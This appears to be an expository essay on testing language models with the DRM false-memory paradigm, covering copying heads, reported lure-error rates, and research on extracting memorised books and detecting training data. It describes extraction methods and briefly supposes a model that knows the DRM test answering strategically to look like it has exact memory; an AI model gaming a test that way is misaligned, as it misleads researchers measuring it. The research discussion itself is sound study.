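Conjoint recognition depends on the assumption that a person who remembers only the gist will answer "yes" whatever the instruction. Stahl and Klauer note that Brainerd and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this in 1999.

A word cannot be both on a list and new, so the rates at which people accept it as "studied" and as "new but related" should add up to the rate at which they accept it as "either". *Deep distortions in faces and places* (Bialer and Brainerd, 2025) reviews experiments with DRM lists in which the two rates added up to significantly more, for both studied words and critical lures, immediately and a week later. Guessing alone can produce such an excess. If someone says "yes" to 20% of all words under every instruction, the two rates add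 up to 40% when they should add up to 20%. Researchers therefore have to estimate guessing from responses to unrelated words before they attribute the excess to gist.

Bialer and Brainerd illustrate the effect with a witness to a petrol station robbery who remembers the kind of place but not the brand. When asked whether it was the BP station, the witness says "yes", and might have said the same about Shell or ExxonMobil.

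This example counts against the theme-only form. Remembering "a petrol station" does not imply that it was the BP station, let alone both BP and Shell. If gist leads people to accept incompatible claims, at least some of their answers must misreport what they remember. The question may be unfair, but the respondent is also turning a vague memory into a specific claim.

Bialer and Brainerd also discuss a simpler explanation, in which people accept any claim whose overall memory strength passes a threshold. If so, acceptance rates for claims that draw on the same memory should rise and fall together. But in earlier experiments on general knowledge, the acceptance rates for true statements and their false alternatives were uncorrelated across questions. The researchers take this as support for two kinds of memory.

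A language model might also break the assumption if it has stored only the list's theme but has read about the DRM test. It could work out that "sleep" is the sort of word an experimenter would leave out, then reject it under the studied-only instruction and accept it under the related-only one. The equations would then indicate exact memory that the model does not have. An experimenter could guard against this by including less obvious related words as well as the critical lure.

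Stahl and Klauer's version of the test drops the assumption. A single group classifies each word as studied, related or unrelated, and the model includes a separate probability for choosing "studied" when a person remembers only the gist. This makes the test easier to run, but the model estimates six quantities from six independent proportions. It can fit almost any set of answers, so a good fit does not show that there are two kinds of memory.

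The better evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. Repeating words raised the estimate of exact memory for studied words without affecting the gist estimates, which rose when more members of a category were on the list. Liu and Brainerd analysed 176 experimental conditions from 26 articles and concluded that the simplified test separates exact from gist memory, although its format makes it harder for people to use exact memory to reject related words. Stahl and Klauer describe their model as a measuring tool rather than a complete theory of recognition, and that seems the right way to treat it with language models too.

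Confidence ratings can also separate these processes. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim, 2026) assumes that people who recall enough of the list to rule out "sleep" will reject it with full confidence, and that people with a phantom recollection of it will accept it with full confidence. Familiarity alone produces a range of ratings. This method requires only one set of instructions. With a language model, though, the experimenter would first have to show that its stated confidence is at least somewhat related to its accuracy.

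### False memories of made-up words

The theme-only form assumes that a lure error comes from a stored concept. In *False memories from nowhere*, Gatti, Petilli and colleagues (2025) tested made-up words, for which people have no ready concept to store.

They measured similarity with fastText, a program that can handle invented words because it represents a word partly through the groups of letters inside it. For "boppies", it averages the embeddings of overlapping pieces such as "boppi" and "oppie", which it has learned from real text. Two invented words can therefore be close together because their pieces occur in similar contexts.

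Sixty-three Italian-speaking students studied 15 lists of 12 made-up words. After each list, they did an unrelated two-minute attention task and then judged four studied words and eight new ones. They correctly accepted 80% of the studied words. They also accepted some new words, from 20% of those closest to the centre of a list down to 9% of those farthest away. Similar spelling explained part of the pattern, but adding the fastText measure improved the predictions.

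Gatti and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if activation spreads between whole words in a mental network, because a made-up word is not in the network. They prefer the idea that people compare a test word with all their stored traces at once. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* describes an early model of this kind, Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which stores only traces of individual experiences. A test word activates each trace according to how similar they are, and the response reflects the sum of these activations.

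With the invented embeddings for "bed", "tired" and "dream", this sum would be higher for "sleep" than for any studied word, even though every studied word is still in the store.

Guitard, Saint-Aubin and colleagues (2025), in *An embedded computational framework of memory*, reproduced false recall with a more elaborate model, which combines MINERVA 2 with a large vocabulary in which words have realistic similarities of meaning, sound and spelling. They compared the model with people in six experiments, each with 100 young adults who had to recall lists in order. The model reproduced people's errors with both words and made-up words, including recall of items that were not on the list.

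These results remove one reason for accepting the theme-only form. A system that keeps every word can still make a lure error, so the error is not evidence that the system discarded the words. But the results also weaken the case for the DRM test. If adding up similarities to intact records is enough to produce the error, a lure effect does not show that the system rebuilt the list from its gist.

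The experiment with made-up words is less decisive than it may appear. The difference between the closest and farthest new words was only 11 percentage points, whereas the lure effect in the 1995 experiments was at least 56. Gatti and colleagues also did not assign each list one critical lure or test that lure on people who had not studied the list. They acknowledge that fuzzy-trace theory could explain the result if familiar parts of words contribute to a gist trace. The students may therefore have formed a vague concept of "boppies" from the parts of the word, even though they had no ready-made one.

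### Two ways of copying text

For a language model with the list in its context window, researchers can look for exact and conceptual memory inside the model itself.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, most of which contain many attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and brings forward information from the tokens with the highest weights. Some heads help the model copy text. For example, a model might split the bird name "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If "w" appears again later in the context, a token-copying head gives a high weight to the earlier "ax" and makes the model more likely to produce "ax" next.

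Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that other heads copy whole words. These concept-copying heads give a high weight to the last token of "waxwing", where the model has usually combined information about the whole word.

To find both kinds, the researchers took one head's output from a run in which the model had something to copy and inserted it into a run in which the model had nothing to copy. If this made the next random token more likely, the head was copying tokens. If the model was copying a real word and the insertion also made the token after next more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. Few heads were among the highest scorers on both measures.

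The researchers then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their output with its average over unrelated text. They gave the models lists of ten items to copy or change. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the results were as follows:

| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Model fails | Little effect |
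| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The effect on whole sentences was more striking. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure", but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B, a later model, rewrote a short piece of code in a more compact style. Feucht and colleagues compare this behavior to that of a patient with a brain injury who read the word "canary" as "parrot". He could still recognize roughly what the word meant, but couldn't access its letters.

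They also showed that the concept-copying heads carry meaning from one language to another. They took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

So the first premise of the theme-only form is false for an intact model with the text in its context, because the model has one mechanism for copying exact tokens and another for copying meanings. When researchers disable much of the exact-copying mechanism, the model behaves more like the system in the objection.

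Results were less clear when the researchers disabled the token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models. The two routes were also harder to separate for single-token words, which include many of the short, common words on DRM lists. These experiments concern text in the context window, so they provide little evidence about what a model has stored in its weights.

### Concepts of words and themes of lists

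The table above shows that the model could still copy lists of English words with its token-copying heads disabled. This matters more for the objection than the paraphrased sentences do, because it means a system that works with concepts may have a separate concept for each word on the list, and therefore something to misremember.

A system that "stores concepts, not words" might keep the meaning of each word but lose its exact form. That loss would explain reporting "hairdresser" when the list had "barber", but not reporting "needle" after "thread", "pin" and "eye". Or the system might keep only a theme for the whole list, such as sewing. The theme-only form of the objection applies only to this second kind of system.

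An experiment could distinguish a system that keeps the meaning of each word from one that keeps only the theme by testing synonyms of studied words alongside the critical lure. The first should accept the synonyms and reject the lure, while the second should accept both. Stahl and Klauer already have suitable materials, including pairs of job titles that mean the same thing and pairs such as "hammer" and "saw" that only share a category. The sleep list would be a poor choice because it includes "slumber", a synonym of the lure.

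### Exact information in shared weights

In the shared-weights form of the objection, the conclusion does not follow from the second premise, because a system can lack a separate record of an item and still have all the information needed to recover it.

Suppose a system has to remember 7 and 3, in that order, but stores only their sum and their difference, 10 and 4. Neither stored number is one of the originals, and changing either original would change both stored numbers. But the system can still recover both originals, because half of 10 + 4 is 7 and half of 10 − 4 is 3. If it had stored only the sum, it could not distinguish 7 and 3 from 6 and 4.

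Language models are much more complicated, but the same distinction applies. They can reproduce some passages word for word, so shared weights can preserve exact information. We can't tell how much of a particular list survived training just from knowing that the weights are shared.

An experimenter could train one copy of a model on a list with "bed" but not "pillow", and another on a matching list with "pillow" but not "bed". If each copy is more likely to accept the word from its own list, its weights contain some information about the individual words. If neither copy shows a preference, the information may be gone, or the experimenter may not have found a question that brings it out.

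### When the objection succeeds

The objection holds when only the theme of the list remains and the test forces a choice between "yes" and "no". Compaction can create this situation. Suppose a summary reads only "the user gave a list of words about sleep", and the model must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether "sleep" was on the list. A "yes" then reflects what the summary left out more than how the model retrieves information.

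The objection fails if the model can say that it doesn't know but still claims to remember "sleep", because the summary does not support that claim. It also fails if the exact words are still in the context window, or if the model can produce them in response to a different question. In those cases the model had the information and did not use it, although the lure effect alone would not show why.

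When a model has seen a list only in training, its answers often cannot settle the objection. An experimenter can refute it by finding a question for which the model's answers distinguish the studied words from equally related words that were not on the list. But if no question tried does so, the weights may still hold a trace of the studied words that those questions did not detect.

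## Whether models report the missing word when the list is in front of them

On the third view, a language model with the list in its context window doesn't need to reconstruct it from knowledge of which words go together. The model can check the fifteen words for "sleep", not find it, and answer "new".

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* gives good reason to think models can do this kind of look-up. The researchers asked six open models to repeat a string of 50 digits. Five repeated it perfectly, and the sixth was right 99% of the time. People typically manage about seven digits. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture, since a person hears each digit once and it fades, while a model can go back to any earlier token.

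But the same experiments show that a model can have a text in its context window and still use it badly. When models had to repeat 15 digits in reverse, accuracy ranged from 0% to 83%. In another task, they had to say whether a letter matched the one from three turns earlier. Every letter was still in the conversation, yet the models were right only 67% to 85% of the time, compared with about 75% for people. So the third view is right about what a model could do with the list, but we still have to measure whether it does so.

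### Six open models and 168 questions

The Minnesota group reported its DRM test in a 2025 version of the paper, which had a different title. The version published in March 2026 lists seven other tasks but not the DRM test. The group tested a small and a large model from each of the Gemma 2 (Google), Llama 3.1 (Meta) and Qwen2 (Alibaba) families, all from 2024. Model names include the size, so Gemma 2 9B has about nine billion weights.

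The researchers repeated the 168-question test with 30 variants of the instructions, because a change in wording or layout can noticeably affect a model's score. They reported accuracy. The right answer for a word that was not on any list is "new", so the false-alarm rate for those words is 100% minus the accuracy.

Gemma 2 9B called 20.2% of the lures "old" and none of the control words, so a general tendency to say "old" can't explain the lure effect. Among the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 1.1% of the lures, and Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B accepted none.

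Qwen2 7B wrongly accepted about a third of the lures and about a third of the control words, so its lure effect was about zero. It accepted more lures than Gemma 2 9B, but this reflects a bias towards answering "old" rather than a greater tendency to false memories. It could find earlier text on some tasks, since it repeated the 50 digits perfectly and had the best score of the six models on the three-turn letter task.

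So the third view holds for three of the large models in this test but fails for Gemma 2 9B, which accepted one lure in five even with every word in front of it. The exact rate is hard to interpret because the questions came in a single conversation, and each answer stayed in the context window for later questions. Calling one lure "old" may therefore have made a model more likely to call later lures "old" too.

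### What lies behind a rate of 11.4%

Three researchers at Syracuse University ran the other direct test, in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. They used 12 of the 1995 lists and combined eight of them into one study list of 120 words. The model then had to mark 48 test words as old or new. In one condition it first solved five sums, such as 5 + 3. Arithmetic takes up students' time and stops them from repeating the words to themselves, but for the model it only adds a line of text and leaves the list in place.

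The model recognised every studied word in both conditions. It also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words, a lure effect of 6 points. The first version of the paper calls the results "highly consistent with the DRM effect observed in humans". The direction is the same, but students in the 1995 study showed an effect of 56 points in the most similar condition.

It is unclear which model produced these numbers. The first version attributes them to a January 2024 preview of GPT-4. The revised version attributes the same two rates to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. A mistake in one of the labels seems more likely than two different models scoring the same to three decimal places. The first version also calls the tested Meta model LLaMA2 in one place and LLaMA-3-8B in another.

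It is also unclear how many errors the 11.4% represents, because the paper does not say how many times the researchers ran this test. The test sheet had 12 critical lures, but only eight could show the effect, because the other four belonged to lists that the model had not studied. A single run could not give 11.4%, since one error in eight is 12.5%. The smallest number of complete runs that gives 11.4% after rounding is 11, with 10 errors on 88 lures. Eleven runs would also fit the other rate, because 7 errors on 132 words is 5.3%. Other numbers of runs are possible, so this is a guess from the rounding.

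If the counts are right, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, even if all the answers were independent. They were not, because the same eight lures came up in every run. A model that accepted "cold" in ten runs out of eleven and rejected the other seven lures every time would also score 11.4%. The effect would then come from a single list and be very weak evidence about lists in general.

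The same paper found no lure errors in two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to the paper's first version, repeating a prompt did not change these models' output. Each zero may therefore rest on one answer to each of eight lures. A model that makes errors on one lure in five would make none on eight lures about one time in six. A likely reason for the identical output is that the software always chose the most probable next token instead of picking partly at random. The researchers attribute it to the models' frozen parameters, but GPT-4's weights do not change between questions either.

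The first version also describes the open models' correct answers as "poor generalization ability", because the models did not extend the studied lists to the missing words. That seems mistaken. The models were asked whether a word appeared in a list they could consult, so a model that rejects "doctor" has answered correctly, and it may still understand that the list is about doctors.

### The same errors in d′

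The table compares two of these models with the students who heard a list and then did arithmetic. The last column gives d′, which here measures how much studying a list increased acceptance of its lure.

| Respondent | Lures called "old" | Comparison words called "old" | Lure effect | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1995 | 72% | 16% | 56 points | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | 6 points | 0.4 |
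| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 20 points | 1.7 to 2.5 |

Gemma 2 9B's effect is about a third of the students' in percentage points, but its d′ is as large as theirs or larger. This is because the model made no errors on control words, and d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, so the zero has to be replaced with a small positive rate. Using half an error in 100 answers gives a d′ of 1.7, while using half an error in 1,000 gives 2.5. The difference in points is the safer guide here, because a respondent with a very low error rate on control words can get a high d′ from a modest number of errors on the missing words.

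The comparison words also differ. The students' 16% is for lures whose lists they never heard. The Syracuse test included four such lures, but the paper gives only a single rate for unstudied words.

The more direct comparison is between lures and studied words. The students could not tell them apart (d′ = −0.2). The Syracuse model had a perfect hit rate, so its d′ again depends on the adjustment. It is about 3.2 if the hit rate is based on one run of 24 studied words, and about 4.1 if it is based on eleven runs. Either way, the model could tell them apart almost perfectly.

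It may be unfair to compare a model that can see the list with students who had heard other lists in between. Marsh and McBride (2026), in *Comparison of emotional and neutral false memories at short- and long-term tests*, tested people after about one second. At that delay, only lists of negative words produced significant false memories. At longer delays, neutral and positive lists did too. Other experiments, such as Abadie and Rousselle's with related words, have found many errors within seconds. But people in these experiments still have to rely on memory. Gemma 2 9B's error is surprising because someone holding the list would hardly ever make it.

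### Invented names in new combinations

The revised Syracuse paper contains a much stronger demonstration that a model can misreport text in front of it. The model studies a set of facts that each place an object in a location, with invented strings of characters as names for both. It then has to say whether particular pairings were in the set. The wrong pairings recombine names it has seen.

The researchers varied the number of facts in which each name occurred, which psychologists call its fan. They used fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20, with 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, giving 20 facts at the lowest level and 400 at the highest. They ran the experiment five times, with new names each time. As the fan increased, false alarms to recombined pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, while hits stayed near 100%.

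In the word-list test, "sleep" is not in the study list, so a model can rule it out by searching for that exact word. In a recombined pair, both names are in the list and only the connection between them is wrong, so the model has to check that they occur in the same fact.

The Syracuse researchers favour a global-matching explanation, which adds up similarities as MINERVA 2 does. A small calculation shows why this would produce their result. Suppose a full match counts 1 and a match on one name counts h. With a fan of N, a studied pair has one full match and 2(N − 1) half matches, while a recombined pair has 2N half matches:

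studied pair = 1 + 2(N − 1)h

recombined pair = 2Nh

The two totals always differ by 1 − 2h, but both grow with N. If h is 0.25, they are 1 and 0.5 at a fan of 1, and 10.5 and 10 at a fan of 20. A threshold of 0.75 separates the two totals at a fan of 1 but accepts everything at a fan of 20. The model did better than that, so it either adjusted its threshold or also used exact checking.

The number of facts in the experiment grew along with the fan, so a longer list may explain part of the rise if the model studied each level separately. The 400 facts at the highest level also include every possible pairing of 20 objects and 20 locations, so the wrong pairs there must have used a name from another level. An earlier version of the experiment avoids the problem of list length by keeping the list at 32 facts, such as "The actor is in the airport". Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% when each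 person and place occurred in two facts instead of one.

This result counts against the strong form of the third view, because every fact was in the context window and the model still accepted many claims that were not. But this error differs from reporting "sleep", because the names were invented and had no theme, so the model cannot have filled in a likely member of a category. If anything, this suggests that models with the text in view are more likely to confuse which things went together than to add a related word.

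In people, the two kinds of error may have more in common. *A global matching model of choice and response times* (2026) applies the same type of explanation to people's false recognition of lures related in meaning and of lures that only sound or look like the studied words. A version of the DRM test for language models could combine the two errors by putting "sleep" on one list and asking whether it was on another.

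### A lax criterion instead of a false memory

Psychologists have long argued over whether accepting a lure reflects memory, even in the original test. Miller and Wolford (1999) proposed in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory* that people demand less evidence for words that fit a list's theme. On this account, a student sees "sleep", realises that it belongs with a list she heard, and says "old" because the word feels faintly familiar, though the same faint familiarity would not persuade her for "dollar".

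The 1995 design could not test this, because it had no lists that contained their lures. Miller and Wolford added some. In their first experiment, 24 students heard lists with and without the lure, as well as lists of unrelated words:

| Kind of word | Called "old" when on a list | Called "old" when not on a list | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical lures | 97% | 81% | 1.37 | −1.19 |
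| Related words | 88% | 36% | 1.63 | −0.35 |
| Unrelated words | 60% | 11% | 1.34 | 0.42 |

Sensitivity here is a measure related to d′, and a lower criterion means a greater readiness to say "old". The students' sensitivity was about the same for all three kinds of word, so hearing "sleep" on the list helped them about as much as hearing any other word. But their criterion was far lower for lures. A second experiment with 19 students gave the same pattern.

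These numbers alone can't establish that the criterion moved. If μ is the average familiarity of a kind of word and c is the threshold, then in the simplest model

P("old") = Φ(μ − c)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. Lowering c by 1 has exactly the same effect as raising μ by 1. Hearing "bed", "rest" and "tired" might make "sleep" more familiar by a fixed amount whether or not it was on the list, and the table would look the same. Miller and Wolford discuss this alternative and reject it, partly because of what happened in free recall. Students wrote down an absent lure for 68% of lists before they had heard any list that included its lure, and for 32% afterwards. Their recall of ordinary related words hardly changed. Once they knew how strong a memory of a real lure was, the psychologists suggest, they expected more of the absent ones.

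David Gallo, Roediger and McDermott replied in 2001 by explaining the trick to some students after the lists but before the recognition test, when the students could still adopt a stricter criterion for words like "sleep". These students still accepted lures at a high rate, which makes a deliberate criterion shift an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out one that people cannot control. The debate continues over emotional words. *Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories* (Cooper, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested these using both a warning about the criterion and a forced choice between words.

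A language model has even better reason than a student to relax its criterion for related words, at least on the Syracuse test sheet. Of the 48 test words, 24 were on the eight studied lists, eight were lures that fitted a list but weren't on it, and 16 were unrelated. A model that said "old" to every word that fitted a theme would get 40 of the 48 right, or 83%, and would accept all eight lures. The tested model accepted about one in nine lures, so it was not doing this, but a weaker tendency in the same direction could still account for its errors.

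Experimenters can settle more of this with models than with people. In an open model, they can read the probability of "old" for each word and check whether the studied words score higher than the lures, regardless of the threshold. They can also make the model choose between two lures, one of which was actually on a list, by asking "Which of these did you see, 'sleep' or 'needle'?" Any extra tendency to accept lures applies to both words, so it can't decide the answer.

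### Lists that models may have read before

The Syracuse lists closely follow the published ones. The prompt first tells the model that it is a participant in a memory experiment, then asks for old/new and remember/know judgments, as the 1995 experiment did. These details give a model trained on text about the DRM test very strong hints that it is taking that test.

This could push the results either way. The model may reject "doctor" as the trick word, or accept it more readily after seeing it so often next to this list in training. The larger models' low rates therefore don't prove that they would be as accurate with unfamiliar material, and the 20.2% for Gemma 2 9B might not hold for other lists either.

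Miller and Wolford's design can detect the problem. They removed one of the list's own words, such as "bed", to make room for the lure, and later asked about the removed word. Someone who had never seen the published list would treat "bed" as one more absent word related to sleep, but a model that had memorised the list might accept it because it appears in the published version. If a model accepts removed words more often than equally strong associates that were never on the list, the published version is influencing its answers.

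New lists would be better, and the model can help make them. Deese's procedure needs only a large number of word associations. An experimenter can pick a target such as "harbour", collect candidate words, and ask the model in separate conversations what each one brings to mind. The words that most often produce "harbour" form the list. This also avoids relying on the associations of Minnesota students in 1954, which may differ from the model's. Choosing words by their embeddings would be quicker, but it could produce lists like the one for "butterfly", whose words often come to mind in response to "butterfly" but rarely prompt it.

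A list built from a model's own associations may suit only that model. To compare models with people, researchers would need to run Deese's check on both and keep only the words that pass both times. The pairing experiment, by contrast, used new names in every run, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training. This is another reason to give that experiment more weight than the 11.4%.

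### Writing the list out

Both groups tested recognition, although the first Syracuse paper often uses the word "recall". The 1995 result was most striking in free recall, where a model would have to come up with "sleep" itself.

Simply asking a model to write out the list would probably not make it report the missing word. Models that can repeat 50 digits can copy 15 words, and with their token-copying heads intact they don't need to rely on the theme. Reversing the list would be harder, since DRM lists have 15 words, the same length as the digit strings that the six Minnesota models often failed to reverse. Dropped or swapped words would be errors of order, but if "sleep" appears in the answer, the model is filling gaps from the theme even though the text is in view.

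Miller and Wolford suggest that in free recall people first think of candidate words and then decide which ones they recognise. Lures come to mind easily at the first step because the list consists of the words most closely associated with them. Students recalled the lure between 83% and 96% of the time when it was on the list, compared with 27% in one experiment and 42% in the other when it was not. A model that copies from its context window can skip the step of thinking of candidates.

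### An experiment that would settle it

All the DRM results above come from models released in 2024 or 2025, many of them small. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could copy the list and check each word against it. That might remove the remaining errors, but this is a guess. The 2026 version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* includes two small reasoning models, which did better on a one-step attention task but not on a card-sorting task that ran over many turns.

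A convincing test would need far more lists than anyone has used so far. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a lure rate of 11.4% and a baseline of 5.3%, an experimenter needs about 320 lures from studied lists and 320 from unstudied ones. These should be different lures, because repeating eight lures forty times would not show whether the effect holds across lists. Each list should be tested in its own conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and with several wordings of the question.

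Half of the studied lists should contain their lures. If the model accepts nearly all the lures that are present, and accepts the absent ones no more often than lures from unstudied lists, the third view is correct for that model. If it accepts the absent ones more often than lures from unstudied lists, the experimenter can ask it, after each "old" response, to quote the word and the words on either side. A model that then withdraws its answer had the list available but did not consult it. A model that invents neighbours for an absent lure such as "sleep" has made a more serious error, because it is also misreporting the text around the word.

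With an open model, the experimenter could also disable the heads that copy exact tokens. If those heads keep the model from falsely reporting the lure, disabling them should increase false alarms, and more for "sleep" than for "copper".

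## Whether the method can test what a model says about its training data

When the list is in the prompt, anyone can settle a dispute about it by rereading the list. With training data this is much harder. The "list" is now a corpus, the whole collection of text used in training, and the model cannot consult it once training ends. Testers seldom can either, since many leading models are closed or only partly disclosed, as Zhu and Yang (2026) note in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*

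It is hard to show that a text is absent from a training corpus, even when the corpus is published. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) wanted documents that were absent from the training data of OLMo 2 1B, so they searched 8.3 tebibytes of text for any overlap of 40 words or more. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that they threw out 156 candidates and warns that shorter or reworded overlaps may remain.

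People who ask what a model remembers of its training data may mean whether it can reproduce a text, whether it can tell that a text was in its training data, or whether it can summarise what it was trained on. A model could have one of these abilities without the others, just as a person can sing a whole song without knowing where they heard it.

### Reproducing a text

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran it on 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that the developers of several of these models had used for training. The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens along each book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce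 exactly the other 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. The product shrinks fast. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. Their results for two novels show how much the answer varies:

| Model and book | Share of book covered at p of 1% or more | At p of 50% or more |
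|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book when given only the first few words of the opening chapter. Guesswork can't explain this, because when researchers tested a novel published after the model's training, no passage apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations had even a ten-trillionth of one per cent chance of being reproduced. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also obtained near-complete copies of a few books from a commercial chatbot model, although most of their attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

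Language models store the exact wording of some texts, not only the concepts. A model that had kept only the story of Harry Potter could not reproduce passage after passage of fifty exact tokens. But *Sandman Slim* was also in Books3, and the same model reproduced almost none of it. Low scores may understate what a model has stored, because Cooper and colleagues found that a longer opening brought out some passages that a shorter one had not.

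Exact matching also misses small slips. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* whose exact continuation had a measured probability of zero, while continuations within five edits of the original had a combined probability of 86%. A single version, one edit away from the original, accounted for 63%. A stable slip like this could be a lure or a variant from another edition of the book. To show that association caused it, an experimenter would have to predict the wrong word beforehand, perhaps by using the word to which a model not trained on the book assigns the highest probability at that point.

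A model can also continue a passage perfectly without remembering it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages that the open Pythia models could continue exactly into three categories. They used "recitation" for passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, "reconstruction" for those that followed a simple repeating or counting pattern, and "recollection" for the rest. Recollection made up 4.5% of the memorised passages in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest. A model can continue "23, 24, 25" with "26" by following the pattern, even if the passage was never in its training data. This sense of "reconstruction" is much narrower than Bartlett's.

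### Completing a text that was never there

The closest counterpart to a critical lure in training comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained their main model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens, then gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document to see whether it would produce the next 25 exactly. It did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

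When only exact copies were deleted, the new model still completed about 40% of the missing passages. When any text sharing five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages was deleted, it completed about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2, which completed 74.4% of the passages it had never seen word for word.

Near-copies in the training data and predictable patterns explain this result, which looks like a strong lure effect. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-copy of every one, which the filter had missed because of small differences. Under the strictest filter, more of the surviving passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced a passage in a more creative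 way.

They then tried to produce the effect on purpose, using texts too recent to be in the models' training data. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text. The most successful method replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different positions each time. After training on such copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete one of the texts word for word. This is possible because in ten copies, the right token for any position appears about five times, while the random replacements hardly ever match one another.

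A DRM list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" does not contain the lure, "sleep". These damaged copies, by contrast, together contain the whole text many times over, even though no single copy is complete. A model that completes an absent text may therefore be putting real pieces together correctly. The missing part would count as a lure only if it were missing from every copy.

Tools that trace a model's output to its training data can only partly help with this. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that searches trillions of training tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool takes each word of the output, finds the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the corpus, and then discards any stretch contained in a longer match. In a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, it matched "Her career took off when she won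 the 1988" and a separate stretch beginning "Eurovision Song Contest". This biography is correct, but a model could also join two real stretches into a false sentence, and the tool would still find a source for each half.

Finding no match is even less informative. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of the tool on code with some of the names changed. Each new name broke a match, and on stretches longer than 15 tokens the tool scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source. In a DRM test, a search can therefore confirm that a word was in the training data much more easily than that an idea was not.

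### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Researchers usually test recognition without asking the model anything. Training on a text makes it easier for the model to predict, so they check whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) reports that models are consistently less uncertain about content from their training data than about other content. But suitable comparison texts are hard to choose. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that when researchers guess afterwards which texts a model probably saw, those texts also differ from the comparison texts in date, source and style, and a detector can score well using those differences alone.

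Banaei and colleagues avoided this with a design that a DRM experimenter could borrow. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by type, length and difficulty. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document they would insert into the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's initial training. The model that the Allen Institute had already released served as a twin, because its data for that stage were identical apart from the insertions. For each document they calculated

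gain = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the twin

and for each pair

effect of inclusion = gain of the inserted document − gain of its partner

For new documents inserted once, the average effect was 0.022, so inclusion made each token about 2% more probable. The effect is real but too small to identify individual documents. An inserted document scored higher than an uninserted one 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At a threshold that 1% of uninserted documents passed, only 3.8% of inserted ones did. Even this result required the twin, which no outside tester would have. The method did much better with repetition, catching most papers once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times.

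The study also found something like a lure effect. Scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted became more probable too, by 0.042 per token, presumably because the new model's training included many similar papers. Inserting a paper added only a further 0.023, so training on similar papers probably raised a paper's probability more than training once on the paper itself would have. The papers may be similar only in layout and style, so this is not evidence that the model associates ideas, but it shows why a raw familiarity score cannot distinguish a studied text from a related one.

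Zhu and Yang question a model about a person or an organisation and judge from similarities among its answers, instead of from its probabilities, whether its training data covered that subject. At best, the method ranked a person who was in the training data above one who was not 97% of the time. This is easier than recognising a document seen once, since a person may appear in many documents.

Their theoretical argument assumes that a model never produces true facts about someone absent from its training data. A lure violates this assumption. If a model is told that a woman teaches surgery, it can add that she works in a hospital, and it will often be right. The accuracy they measured does not depend on the assumption, but an investigator would be wrong to treat each correct detail as proof that the person was in the training data.

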